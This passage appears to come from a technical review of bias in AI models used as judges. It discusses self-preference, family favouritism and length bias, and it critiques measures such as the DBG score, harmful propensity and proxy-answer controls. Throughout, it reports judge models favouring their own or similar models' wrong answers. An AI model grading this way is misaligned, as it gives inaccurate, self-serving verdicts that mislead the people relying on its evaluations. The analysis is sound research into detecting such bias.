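The Qwen and Yi judges gave their own families the same extra support. The uncorrected measure shows a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge but none for the Yi judge, whose bias was hidden because Yi's answers were the weakest. That measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability, compared with −0.24 for the corrected measure.

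The average difference of 6.7 points also includes the other judges' biases. Support adds up to a fixed total, so a judge that favours its own family must give less to the rest. Without any family preference, average support would be 50% both from a family's own judge and from the others. In the study it was 55.1% from a family's own judge and 48.3% from the others, so about 5 of the 6.7 points come from judges favouring their own family, and the rest come from the other judges favouring theirs.

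Adding human verdicts as a control for quality did not reduce the effect. On the 248 items where this was possible, the coefficient for belonging to the same family rose from 0.370 to 0.382. Since the human labels were noisy, this check could have missed small differences in quality.

### Do the panel's errors cancel?

Chen and colleagues justify their panel by assuming that each member's bias is small or that the biases vary around zero and so roughly cancel. As with human raters, averaging reduces only errors that differ between panel members.

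Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The 1,000 items each had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

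k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation).

For nine judges this is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A panel of only the best judge from each family was worth slightly less than the full panel, at 1.9 independent votes, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Similarly, on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, the panel was worth 2.0 independent votes, and its accuracy of 92.7% was below the best single judge's 95.5%.

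Some of this overlap comes from items that are hard for everyone. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and Kohli estimates with the same formula that ten people would be worth only four to six independent votes. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Overlapping errors that have nothing to do with length or authorship only make the panel less precise than its size suggests, without distorting the DBG score. Errors that follow a feature of the answers do more damage, because they push the panel's win rates in one direction, and adding more prompts doesn't correct this. Kohli found a pattern of this kind. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of the mistakes were incorrect verdicts of "contradiction".

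### Similar models and shared training data

Members of a panel may also favour an answer because its author thinks as they do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

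On questions with two options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured each model's true accuracy with a multiple-choice version of the same 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

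This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will accept it from any model, and models similar to the judge give the same wrong answers more often. Either way, the DBG score comes out too low if the panel resembles the judge under test, because the two share many mistakes, and too high if the panel resembles the rival model.

The problem may be growing. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models on a public leaderboard, all from early 2025 or before, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

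Choosing a panel from other families does not guarantee independence either. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies student models, which are trained on text that another model generated. Judges favoured a student when they were related to the model that generated its training data, whether the two were the same model, one had inherited from the other, or both belonged to one family. A panel member can therefore be biased towards an answer that neither it nor any model in its family wrote.

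Training data can also make self-preference shrink. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, and the resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1% and 1.1%. The versions that the developers had tuned on different data scored 6.1% and 7.6%. The shared training may have made the judges fairer, or it may have made the two models' answers so alike that there was less to prefer. (Rewriting both models' answers in a single style also lowered the scores.)

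### When the panel shares the bias

Length is the most likely bias for a panel to share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 answers from 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how verbose the answers were, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across models, the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings.

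The gap between 0.87 and 0.44 overstates the difference between judges and people. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and random error weakens any correlation. Correcting for this by dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives 0.79, which is not far below the judges' figure. The raters were also scoring verbosity rather than quality, and verbosity ought to track length. So the result shows that three judges from different companies respond to length in much the same way, but not that they reward it.

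Verdicts on quality are better evidence. On average, the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested chose the longer answer more often than people did. In the medical study's simulated consultations, doubling the length of a conversation was associated with a rank 1.7 to 3.0 places higher, depending on which of the eight judges ranked it, though the longer conversations may also have been better.

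A panel measures how far a judge deviates from other judges, so it can miss a bias they share or make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose two answers are equally good, and every panel member has a bias of 0.5 towards the longer one. If a judge with the same bias wrote the longer answer, both it and the panel will give that answer a win rate of 62%, and the judge's DBG score will be zero. If an unbiased judge wrote the shorter answer, it will give that answer 50% and the panel will give it 38%, so the only unbiased judge will have a DBG score of 12 points. Adding more judges with the same bias would not change either score, so detecting the error requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the verdicts of similar models.

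## Tasks with checkable answers

On some tasks a program can check whether an answer is right, so gold labels don't require human raters or a panel of models. The program compares the final result of a maths problem with the known solution, compares the option chosen in a multiple-choice question with the answer key, and runs code on test cases. The length, style and author of an answer don't affect the check, so these labels are free of the biases that raters or panel members may share with a judge.

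The labels still contain some errors. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that automatic checks rejected some correct answers because of minor formatting differences. They also had GPT-4o-mini check the answers, and dropped those where it disagreed with the automatic checks. A model can also pick the right option by guessing, and code with a bug can pass an incomplete set of tests.

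### Legitimate share and harmful propensity

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, by Chen and colleagues, is the main study of self-preference on such tasks and introduced the terms legitimate and harmful self-preference. (A different Chen led the work on the DBG score.) The study tested 11 judges from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

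The tasks were 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (from MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, without being told who wrote them. They had to give their verdict immediately, as a single letter for A, B or a tie.

To separate legitimate from harmful self-preference, Chen and colleagues used only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They defined two rates:

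- The legitimate share is how often the judge's own answer was correct, out of the times the judge chose it.
- The harmful propensity is how often the judge chose its own answer, out of the times that answer was wrong and the opponent's was right.

The legitimate share and the harmful propensity can both be high. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct in 90 of 100 such pairs. The judge chooses its own answer in 85 of those 90 pairs, and in 8 of the 10 pairs where that answer is wrong. It therefore chooses its own answer 93 times, and the legitimate share is 85 out of 93, or 91%. The harmful propensity is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

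The table shows some of the results, averaged over the seven opponents.

| Judge | Legitimate share, MATH500 | Harmful propensity, MATH500 | Harmful propensity, MMLU | Harmful propensity, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0% | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
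| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.2% | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

When the strongest models chose their own answers on MATH500, they were right in about 95 to 97% of cases. Yet Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and its opponent's was right. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models are mostly justified in favouring their own answers, but are also more prone to harmful self-preference on the few questions they get wrong. But Llama-3.3-70B was much less prone to harmful self-preference on MATH500 than Qwen2.5-3B, and the link between model strength and harmful self-preference was weak on MBPP+.

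### Why a high legitimate share is weak evidence of good judgment

If a judge always chose its own answer regardless of content, its legitimate share would equal the share of pairs in which its answer was the correct one. A judge whose answer was the correct one in 97% of pairs would therefore have a legitimate share of 97%.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of seven opponents. Against five of them, it chose its own answer every time that answer was wrong and the opponent's was right. Its accuracy as a judge against those five was still 92% to 99%, because its own answers were nearly always the correct ones. Always picking Qwen's answer would have been at least as accurate.

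This also weakens the study's finding that better problem-solvers are better judges. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.71 to 0.90, depending on the task. But a judge that always chose its own answer would become more accurate as its answers improved, so some of the correlation could arise without any skill at judging.

The 86% average rests on few problems. Qwen's accuracy against Mistral-7B was 98.8% on at most 500 pairs, so it made at most six mistakes. Its 100% harmful propensity against that opponent comes from six problems or fewer, but counts as much in the average as the result for any other opponent. Harmful propensity was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small, the two opponents over which Qwen preferred itself least often.

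The opponent made an even larger difference on MMLU. Excluding the two smallest judges, the harmful propensity was 11% to 31% against GPT-4o and 88% to 100% against Llama-3.2-1B. This gap is more likely to come from the small model's poor explanations than from judges simply liking their own writing. When a model with 1 billion parameters gets a question right and a much larger one gets it wrong, the small model has probably guessed in many cases and explained its answer poorly. The answer key records only that the chosen option was right. The harmful propensity therefore depends partly on how convincing the opponent's correct answers are.

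### Why larger models look less biased in one study and more biased in another

In the DBG study, Chen and colleagues found that larger Qwen models were less biased, but on MATH500, larger Qwen models were more likely to choose their own wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives a formula that shows how both results could be true of the same models.

The DBG score is an average bias: the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the true win rate. To see what goes into it, let w be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Let h be how often the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is worse, and r how often it rejects its own answer when that answer is better. With no ties, the judge gives its own answers a win rate of

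w(1 − r) + (1 − w)h.

Subtracting the true win rate, w, leaves

average bias = (1 − w)h − wr.

The first term is the credit the judge wrongly gives its own answers, and the second is the credit it wrongly withholds from them.

| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer is better (w) | 80% | 40% |
| Chooses own answer when it is worse (h) | 70% | 40% |
| Rejects own answer when it is better (r) | 10% | 40% |
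| Unearned credit, (1 − w)h | 14 points | 24 points |
| Missed credit, wr | 8 points | 16 points |
| Average bias | 6 points | 8 points |

The weak judge makes mistakes 40% of the time whether its own answer is better or worse, so its verdicts don't suggest that it favours itself. Its average bias is higher than the strong judge's, but it is positive only because random mistakes raise the win rate of the weaker model in a pair. The strong judge makes mistakes 70% of the time when its own answer is worse and only 10% of the time when its own answer is better. Its average bias is small because its own answer is rarely worse.

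So as models improve, their average bias can fall even while they become more likely to choose their own wrong answers. The average bias shows how far a judge distorts a leaderboard, but finding out whether the judge treats its own answers differently requires looking at h and r separately.

But the formula probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reanalysed the DBG study's data for AlpacaEval and calculated h directly. It fell from 49.8% for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 22.3% for the one with 32 billion. But on MATH500, h was 57.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 71.0% for the 32-billion one. The weights w and 1 − w can't account for this difference, since h doesn't include them.

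The two studies used different tasks and different gold labels, and either could explain the difference in their results. A judge that gets a maths problem wrong has a definite reason to reject the correct answer, which it doesn't have when judging responses to an open-ended request for advice.

### Splitting accuracy by length

Length bias can be measured in a similar way, by comparing a judge's accuracy on two groups of pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines it as

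accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

On pairs of answers to questions about images, this difference was 32.9 points for GPT-4o, 26.7 for Llama-3.2-90B and 9.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Saito and colleagues' score uses the same subtraction, but errors in the human labels could give even a perfect judge a high score. If the gold labels contain no errors, a perfect judge scores exactly zero. The vision study has only part of this advantage because its labels are human preferences, and the researchers corrected only the mistakes they noticed.

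A judge that makes mistakes but has no length bias will be equally accurate on pairs where the correct answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter only if the two groups are equally hard. In the logistic model of quality plus bias, suppose the correct answer is better by 0.9 in every pair and the judge has a bias of 0.5 towards the longer answer. It will be right 80% of the time when the correct answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter, a difference of 20 points. But suppose that models write long, unfocused answers when they can't solve a problem, and that this makes their mistakes easy to spot. Pairs with a long wrong answer would then be easier, which would raise accuracy when the correct answer is shorter and hide some of the length bias.

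The score also doesn't separate a preference for length from a preference for detail. The vision researchers had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, and then split the judges' accuracy by whether that answer was the better one. As a judge, GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when the better answer was the more informative one and 26.3% of the time when it was the less informative one, a difference of 59 points. When the researchers padded the shorter answers until the lengths nearly matched, a difference of 44.6 points remained. Much of what looks like a preference for length may therefore be a preference for detail. Judging prompts commonly ask for detail, but preferring it becomes a problem when the extra detail is false.

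### Pairs written by the same model

Tan and colleagues tried to remove differences in length and style when they built JudgeBench. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, a judge can't score well by favouring its own answers or one model's style. The correct answers averaged 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.

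Tan and colleagues say that this effectively mitigates length bias. It does make a preference for long answers unlikely to raise a judge's score. But the averages are for the whole set, and the two answers in a given pair may still differ a lot in length. A judge with a length bias would gain accuracy on the pairs where the correct answer is longer and lose it on the others. If the two groups were the same size, the judge in the logistic example would be right 70% of the time overall, compared with 71% without the bias. With so small a difference, detecting the bias would still require splitting the pairs by length.

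### Questions the judge got wrong

Every case that counts towards a judge's harmful propensity involves a question that the judge answered incorrectly, so the high rates have another possible explanation. Suppose a judge calculates that the answer to a problem is 12, when it is really 15. It will reject 15 and accept 12 whichever model wrote them, so it will choose its own wrong answer nearly every time even without self-preference bias.

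JudgeBench offers some support for this explanation. Tan and colleagues compared how often four models could solve the questions with how often they could pick the correct answer from a pair. For three of the models, the two figures were within about two points of each other. (Coding was an exception: Claude-3.5-Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but picked the correct answer in only 64% of the pairs.)

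They also built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude-3.5-Sonnet. As a judge, Claude had been right on 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs, but it was right on only 44.8% of its own. Self-preference can't explain the drop, because Claude had written both answers. The pairs came from questions that Claude sometimes got wrong, and it was bad at judging them. They may also have been harder in general, since GPT-4o did slightly worse on them than on its own pairs, at 53.9% compared with 56.6%. (Tan and colleagues count a verdict that reverses with the order of the answers as wrong, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%.)

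The harmful propensity alone therefore doesn't show how much of a judge's preference comes from having written the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* addresses this by also testing the judge on other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

When Chen and colleagues let judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, the harmful propensity on MATH500 fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. The judges compared the same answers as before, so the drop came from how they judged. But reasoning also gives a judge a second chance to solve the problem, and a judge that finds its own mistake can correct its verdict without becoming less biased. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controlled for question difficulty and found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces the bias.

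The study also tested models that DeepSeek had trained for long reasoning, and their rates were usually lower still. This comparison is less direct because those models judged their own answers, and they got different questions wrong.

### Correctness is only part of quality

Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should compare answers on three things in order: whether they follow the instructions, whether they are correct, and whether people like their style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2" because it attempts the question. The judge should decide on style only when both answers follow the instructions and are correct.

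Tests based on correctness mostly leave out pairs in which both answers are right. Chen and colleagues excluded these pairs because checking correctness doesn't show which of two correct solutions is clearer. Such pairs are often close, and bias changes the most verdicts when pairs are close. A judge could pick the correct answer whenever there was only one and still favour its own style when both were correct.

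Chen and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to more subjective tasks. They suggest that self-preference comes from properties of the model, such as its familiarity with its own style, which don't depend on whether a task has an answer key. They also point out that subjective tasks often have checkable parts. Judging a persuasive essay, for instance, includes checking its facts and logic.

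This argument is reasonable for the factual parts of an essay but weaker for the rest. Some of the harmful self-preference on maths problems probably occurs because the judge is wrong about the solution, and it can't be wrong in the same way about which of two travel posts is more engaging. The trends on MATH500 and AlpacaEval are another reason for caution. The rate rises with model size on one kind of task and falls on the other, so it can't be used to predict how the same judge will behave on both.

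## Comparing answers matched for quality

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may have made the same mistake both when answering and when judging. To find out whether authorship matters, a researcher can test how the judge treats an equally good or bad answer from another source. In the logistic model of quality plus bias, matching two answers for quality sets the quality gap between them to zero, so an unbiased judge should choose each half the time.

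Matching keeps the judge fixed and changes the answer. Both *The Judge Is Not Impartial* and Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answer fixed and compared judges. Their method needs no matched answers, but it uses the other judges as the standard. Matching avoids this if someone can tell which answers are equally good.

### Ties between answers of different lengths

The simplest matched pairs are ones that people have already rated as ties. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to test judges that take speech as input. They selected text conversations from Chatbot Arena that would also work as spoken conversations and converted them to audio with a speech synthesizer. Among the pairs that the original voters had called ties, they examined those in which one answer was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every judge they tested, including GPT-4o-Audio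 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, tended to choose the longer answer (p < 0.01), even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

A judge's preference for the longer answer in tied pairs is direct evidence of length bias only if every tie means equal quality. Each tie is one person's vote, and some voters will have missed a real difference. If the longer answer is better in 60% of the tied pairs, a perfect judge will choose it 60% of the time.

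If the voters have a length bias, the longer answer in a tied pair is probably slightly worse, and a judge with the same bias will also rate the pair a tie. So the test measures how much more the judge favours length than the voters do, plus any quality difference that the voters missed.

The prompt also told the judges to declare ties sparingly, so a very slight preference for length could have decided many verdicts. Manakul and colleagues argue that the bias does little harm to rankings, because ties make up only about 20% of the data and the bias doesn't favour particular models. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. But the argument would fail if some models regularly wrote longer answers than other models of the same quality.

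### Answers with nearly equal scores

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* applies the same idea to authorship, with model scores in place of votes. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good answers by the others, with each pair shown in both orders.

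The study measures bias as the percentage of pairs in which a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline from pairs that other models wrote. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias of the twenty judges, at 30.7 points (74.1% against a baseline of 43.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −22.9 points (19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%).

To get the baseline, the researchers take pairs of equally good answers by two other models, name one answer the target, and count how often the judge chooses it in both orders. Each pair counts twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. LongCat's baseline of 43.4% means that it did so on about 87% of pairs.

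Subtracting the baseline can't remove general preferences for length or style, although the study says it does. A judge that likes long answers chooses the target when it is longer and rejects it when it is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. But if the judge also writes long answers, its measured self-preference will still rise. This is acceptable if the aim is to measure all the extra favour a judge shows its own answers, since under blind judging that favour must come from features of the text. However, the score can't separate self-preference from an ordinary length bias.

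The matching is also loose. The two scoring models gave the same answer scores that differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance of 0.25. When three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, they agreed with the scores on 79.8% of pairs about whether the two answers were equal. (The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases.)

As with human ratings, matching on noisy scores doesn't remove all of the real quality difference between authors. If one model's answers are better on average, its answer in a "matched" pair will usually still be the better one. This could have inflated LongCat's result, because its answers scored well. It can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote high-scoring answers but rejected them more than any other judge did.

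### Replacing the judge's losing answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* matches answers by outcome instead of by score. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer lost to a rival's answer, according to the gold label.
2. Find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to the rival's. This is the proxy answer.
3. Have the judge compare its own answer with the rival's, and record the probability it gives to choosing its own.
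4. Have the judge compare the proxy answer with the same rival's answer, and record the probability it gives to choosing the proxy.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The result is the judge's excess preference for its own losing answer. The judge never compares its own answer with the proxy directly. The researchers run each comparison in both orders and average the two probabilities. If a question has several proxies, they average over those as well.

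The judge in the earlier example gets 12 for a maths problem whose answer is 15. If it gives its own "12" an 80% chance against the rival's "15", and gives another model's "12" the same 80%, the excess is zero, so the judge isn't favouring itself even though it gets the problem wrong.

The researchers applied the test to 37,448 evaluation pairs in reproductions of four earlier studies. Two are the studies by Chen and colleagues, one on checkable tasks and the other on the DBG score. The third is Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's 2024 experiment on news summaries, and the fourth is Mahbub and Feng's 2025 work on reading-comprehension questions. The table shows some of the results.

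| Judge | Task | Picks its own losing answer | Picks a proxy's losing answer | Excess (points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
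| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 | 873 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Llama-3.1-8B picked wrong answers on MMLU about as often whether it had written them or not, so its 35.5% rate is not evidence of self-preference bias. Llama-3.3-70B also picked many wrong answers by other models, but it picked its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more often.

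The proxies help explain why judges so often rejected correct answers by Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest opponent on MMLU. Llama-3.1-70B preferred its own wrong answers to that model's correct ones 88.9% of the time, but it preferred the proxies' wrong answers to them 90.3% of the time. The small model's correct answers were apparently so unconvincing that almost any wrong answer beat them. Qwen2.5-32B preferred its own wrong answers 99.9% of the time and the proxies' wrong answers 91.4% of the time. This difference of 8.5 points could not have been much larger, because the proxies' rate was already so high.

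The control also changes how self-preference appears to vary with model size. Without it, larger Qwen models picked their own losing answers less often on AlpacaEval but generally more often on MMLU. With it, the excess rises with size on both benchmarks, from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 11.9 points at 32 billion on AlpacaEval, and from 2.8 points at 3 billion to 19.3 at 72 billion on MMLU. The larger models made fewer mistakes on AlpacaEval overall, but more of the mistakes they did make favoured their own answers.

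### What the 89.6% figure means

The best-known number from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is 89.6%, which the paper describes in different ways. According to the main text, a judge's uncertainty about hard questions accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and only 10.4% exceeds the control. The abstract could give the opposite impression, because it says the examples that remain statistically significant cover 89.6% of self-preference. According to the conference's lay summary, the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

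The results support the wording in the main text. For each combination of judge and task, the researchers calculated how far the rate fell once they subtracted the proxies' rate. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, it fell from 54.1 to 20.0, a 63% drop. The average drop was 89.6% across 50 of the 54 combinations, excluding the four on news summaries.

In 28 of the 54 combinations, the excess was positive and statistically significant, far more than chance would produce, so the preceding figure should not be read as a count of cases without self-preference.

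Much of the fall comes from a change of baseline. The original rate compares the judge with one that never picks a losing answer, while the excess compares it with one that picks its own losing answers no more often than other models' losing answers. A judge that chooses at random has an original rate of 50% and an excess of zero, which counts as a 100% fall. The smallest Qwen model does almost exactly this on AlpacaEval. A negative excess counts as a fall of more than 100%, such as 167% for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, and offsets smaller falls elsewhere.

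The percentage can also make a considerable bias look small. If a judge picks its own losing answers 50% of the time and other models' losing answers 40% of the time, subtracting the second rate from the first removes 80% of its measured self-preference, yet the judge still favours its own answers by 10 percentage points. Reporting both rates and their difference is clearer.

Both measures are valid. If Qwen2.5-72B grades its own maths, it will accept wrong answers at the original rate, whatever the cause. The excess is more useful for finding out whether another judge of similar skill would treat those answers more fairly.

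The main test also uses only questions on which the judge's own answer lost, so the 89.6% figure doesn't measure bias on questions where that answer won. A biased judge may favour its winning answers too, by choosing them more reliably than it chooses other models' winning answers.

### Are two losing answers equally bad?

The proxy test assumes that the judge's losing answer and the proxy's losing answer should be treated the same. But the gold label shows only that both lost, and they may still differ in quality. One may contain a single slip in the last line, while the other makes no sense from the start.

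Suppose the rival's answer is better than the judge's own by 1 and better than the proxy's by 2 on the logistic scale. An unbiased judge will pick its own answer 27% of the time and the proxy's 12% of the time, so the test will show an excess of 15 percentage points.

This kind of mismatch would tend to make strong judges look biased towards themselves and weak judges look biased against themselves, because strong models' wrong answers are probably more plausible than those of weaker models. The MMLU results follow this pattern, with 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and −12.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. The rise in excess with model size could also come partly from mismatch. But strong judges don't always have a positive excess, since Llama-3.3-70B's was slightly negative on MATH500.

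On AlpacaEval, errors in the gold labels add to the problem. Suppose the judge's answers are really better than the rival's on 70% of prompts and the proxy's are better on 50%, and the panel that supplies the labels is right 85% of the time. When the panel labels the judge's answer as the loser, it is wrong in 29% of cases, compared with 15% for the proxy's answer. If the judge is also right 85% of the time, has no bias and makes mistakes independently of the panel, it will pick its own "losing" answers 35.4% of the time and the proxy's 25.5%. Label errors alone therefore produce an excess of about 10 points, close to the result for Qwen2.5-32B. The effect would be smaller if the judge and the panel tended to make the same mistakes.

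As one check, the researchers compared each judge's win rate with the average win rate of its proxies. The correlation was 0.85, and the two rates were close in most cases. Part of that correlation arises because every model wins more often against a weak opponent, so it doesn't show that the judge and its proxies were equally strong on a given task.

Two other checks use stricter matching. One keeps only proxies that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, and the other keeps only the two proxies whose overall accuracy was closest to the judge's. The table gives the excess in points, averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+.

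| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Closest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 | −3.1 | −3.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 | −4.8 | −6.1 |

The researchers conclude that their results hold whichever proxies they use. This is broadly true for the small models but less so for the judges with the largest excess. For the first three judges in the table, the average excess falls from 9.6 points with all proxies to 4.6 with proxies of similar accuracy. Only Qwen2.5-72B's excess, at 7.9 points, is still about two standard errors above zero. Differences in ability may therefore explain much of what looked like self-preference in strong judges.

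The check on identical wrong answers gives better evidence of a bias. If both solutions end in "12", the judge's agreement with that answer can't explain why it prefers one of them. Yet the same three judges favoured their own solutions by 8 to 13 points, with standard errors of about 2.5. A strong model's solution may still be more convincing than a weak model's when both reach the same wrong answer. A stricter test would combine the two checks, using proxies of similar ability that made the same mistake, but few examples would qualify.

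Proxies from the judge's own family could hide some of the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour answers from their own family, so Qwen2.5-72B may also favour answers by Qwen2.5-7B. If it does, using the smaller model as a proxy subtracts part of the preference that the test is meant to measure. But leaving out proxies from the same family changed the average excess by only about 0.3 points.

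### News summaries and small samples

The most negative results came from the news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo picked their own losing summaries 47% to 50% of the time and the proxies' losing summaries 67% to 70% of the time. The excess was therefore −18 to −23 points on both sets of articles.

These judges may have been biased against their own summaries, but it is at least as likely that the proxies were poorly matched to them in quality. GPT-4's proxies were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and Hermes-3-405B, all released more than a year after GPT-4. A losing summary by one of them may well be better than a losing summary by GPT-4. The gold labels came from a single model, GPT-5, and the researchers used only some of the possible proxies because more labels would have cost too much. Neither of the stricter checks covered the news summaries.

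The main difficulty with strong judges is a lack of data, because the test requires questions that the judge got wrong and strong judges get few wrong. Qwen2.5-72B has only 20 such examples on MATH500, compared with 144 for Llama-3.2-3B. If those 20 examples are independent, the published p-value implies that the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point excess runs from roughly 10 to 30 points. Results for Qwen models of intermediate size vary erratically, from 9.4 points at 7 billion parameters to −2.8 at 14 billion and 12.4 at 32 billion, each based on fewer than 30 examples.

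The shortage gets worse as models improve, because a judge that solves every problem on a test leaves no failures to measure. Harder questions would produce more failures, but fewer of the proxies would then be close to the judge in ability.

### Retesting chain-of-thought judging

Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers much less often if they reasoned step by step (chain-of-thought) before giving a verdict. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated this test with five judges and found weaker evidence for the effect.

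The large drop on MATH500 did not reappear. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B had fallen from 56.9% to 19.3% in the original study, but was now 49.7% without reasoning and 46.6% with it. The next table shows the excess over the proxies, in points, without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
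| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

With reasoning, the excess fell in 11 of the 15 combinations, including all five on MMLU. This is more favourable to reasoning than the researchers' summary, which calls the findings inconsistent and reports that self-preference rose with reasoning for Qwen models and on MMLU. On MMLU, the rate before subtracting the proxies did rise for four of the five judges. On MATH500, the excess rose by 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 21 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

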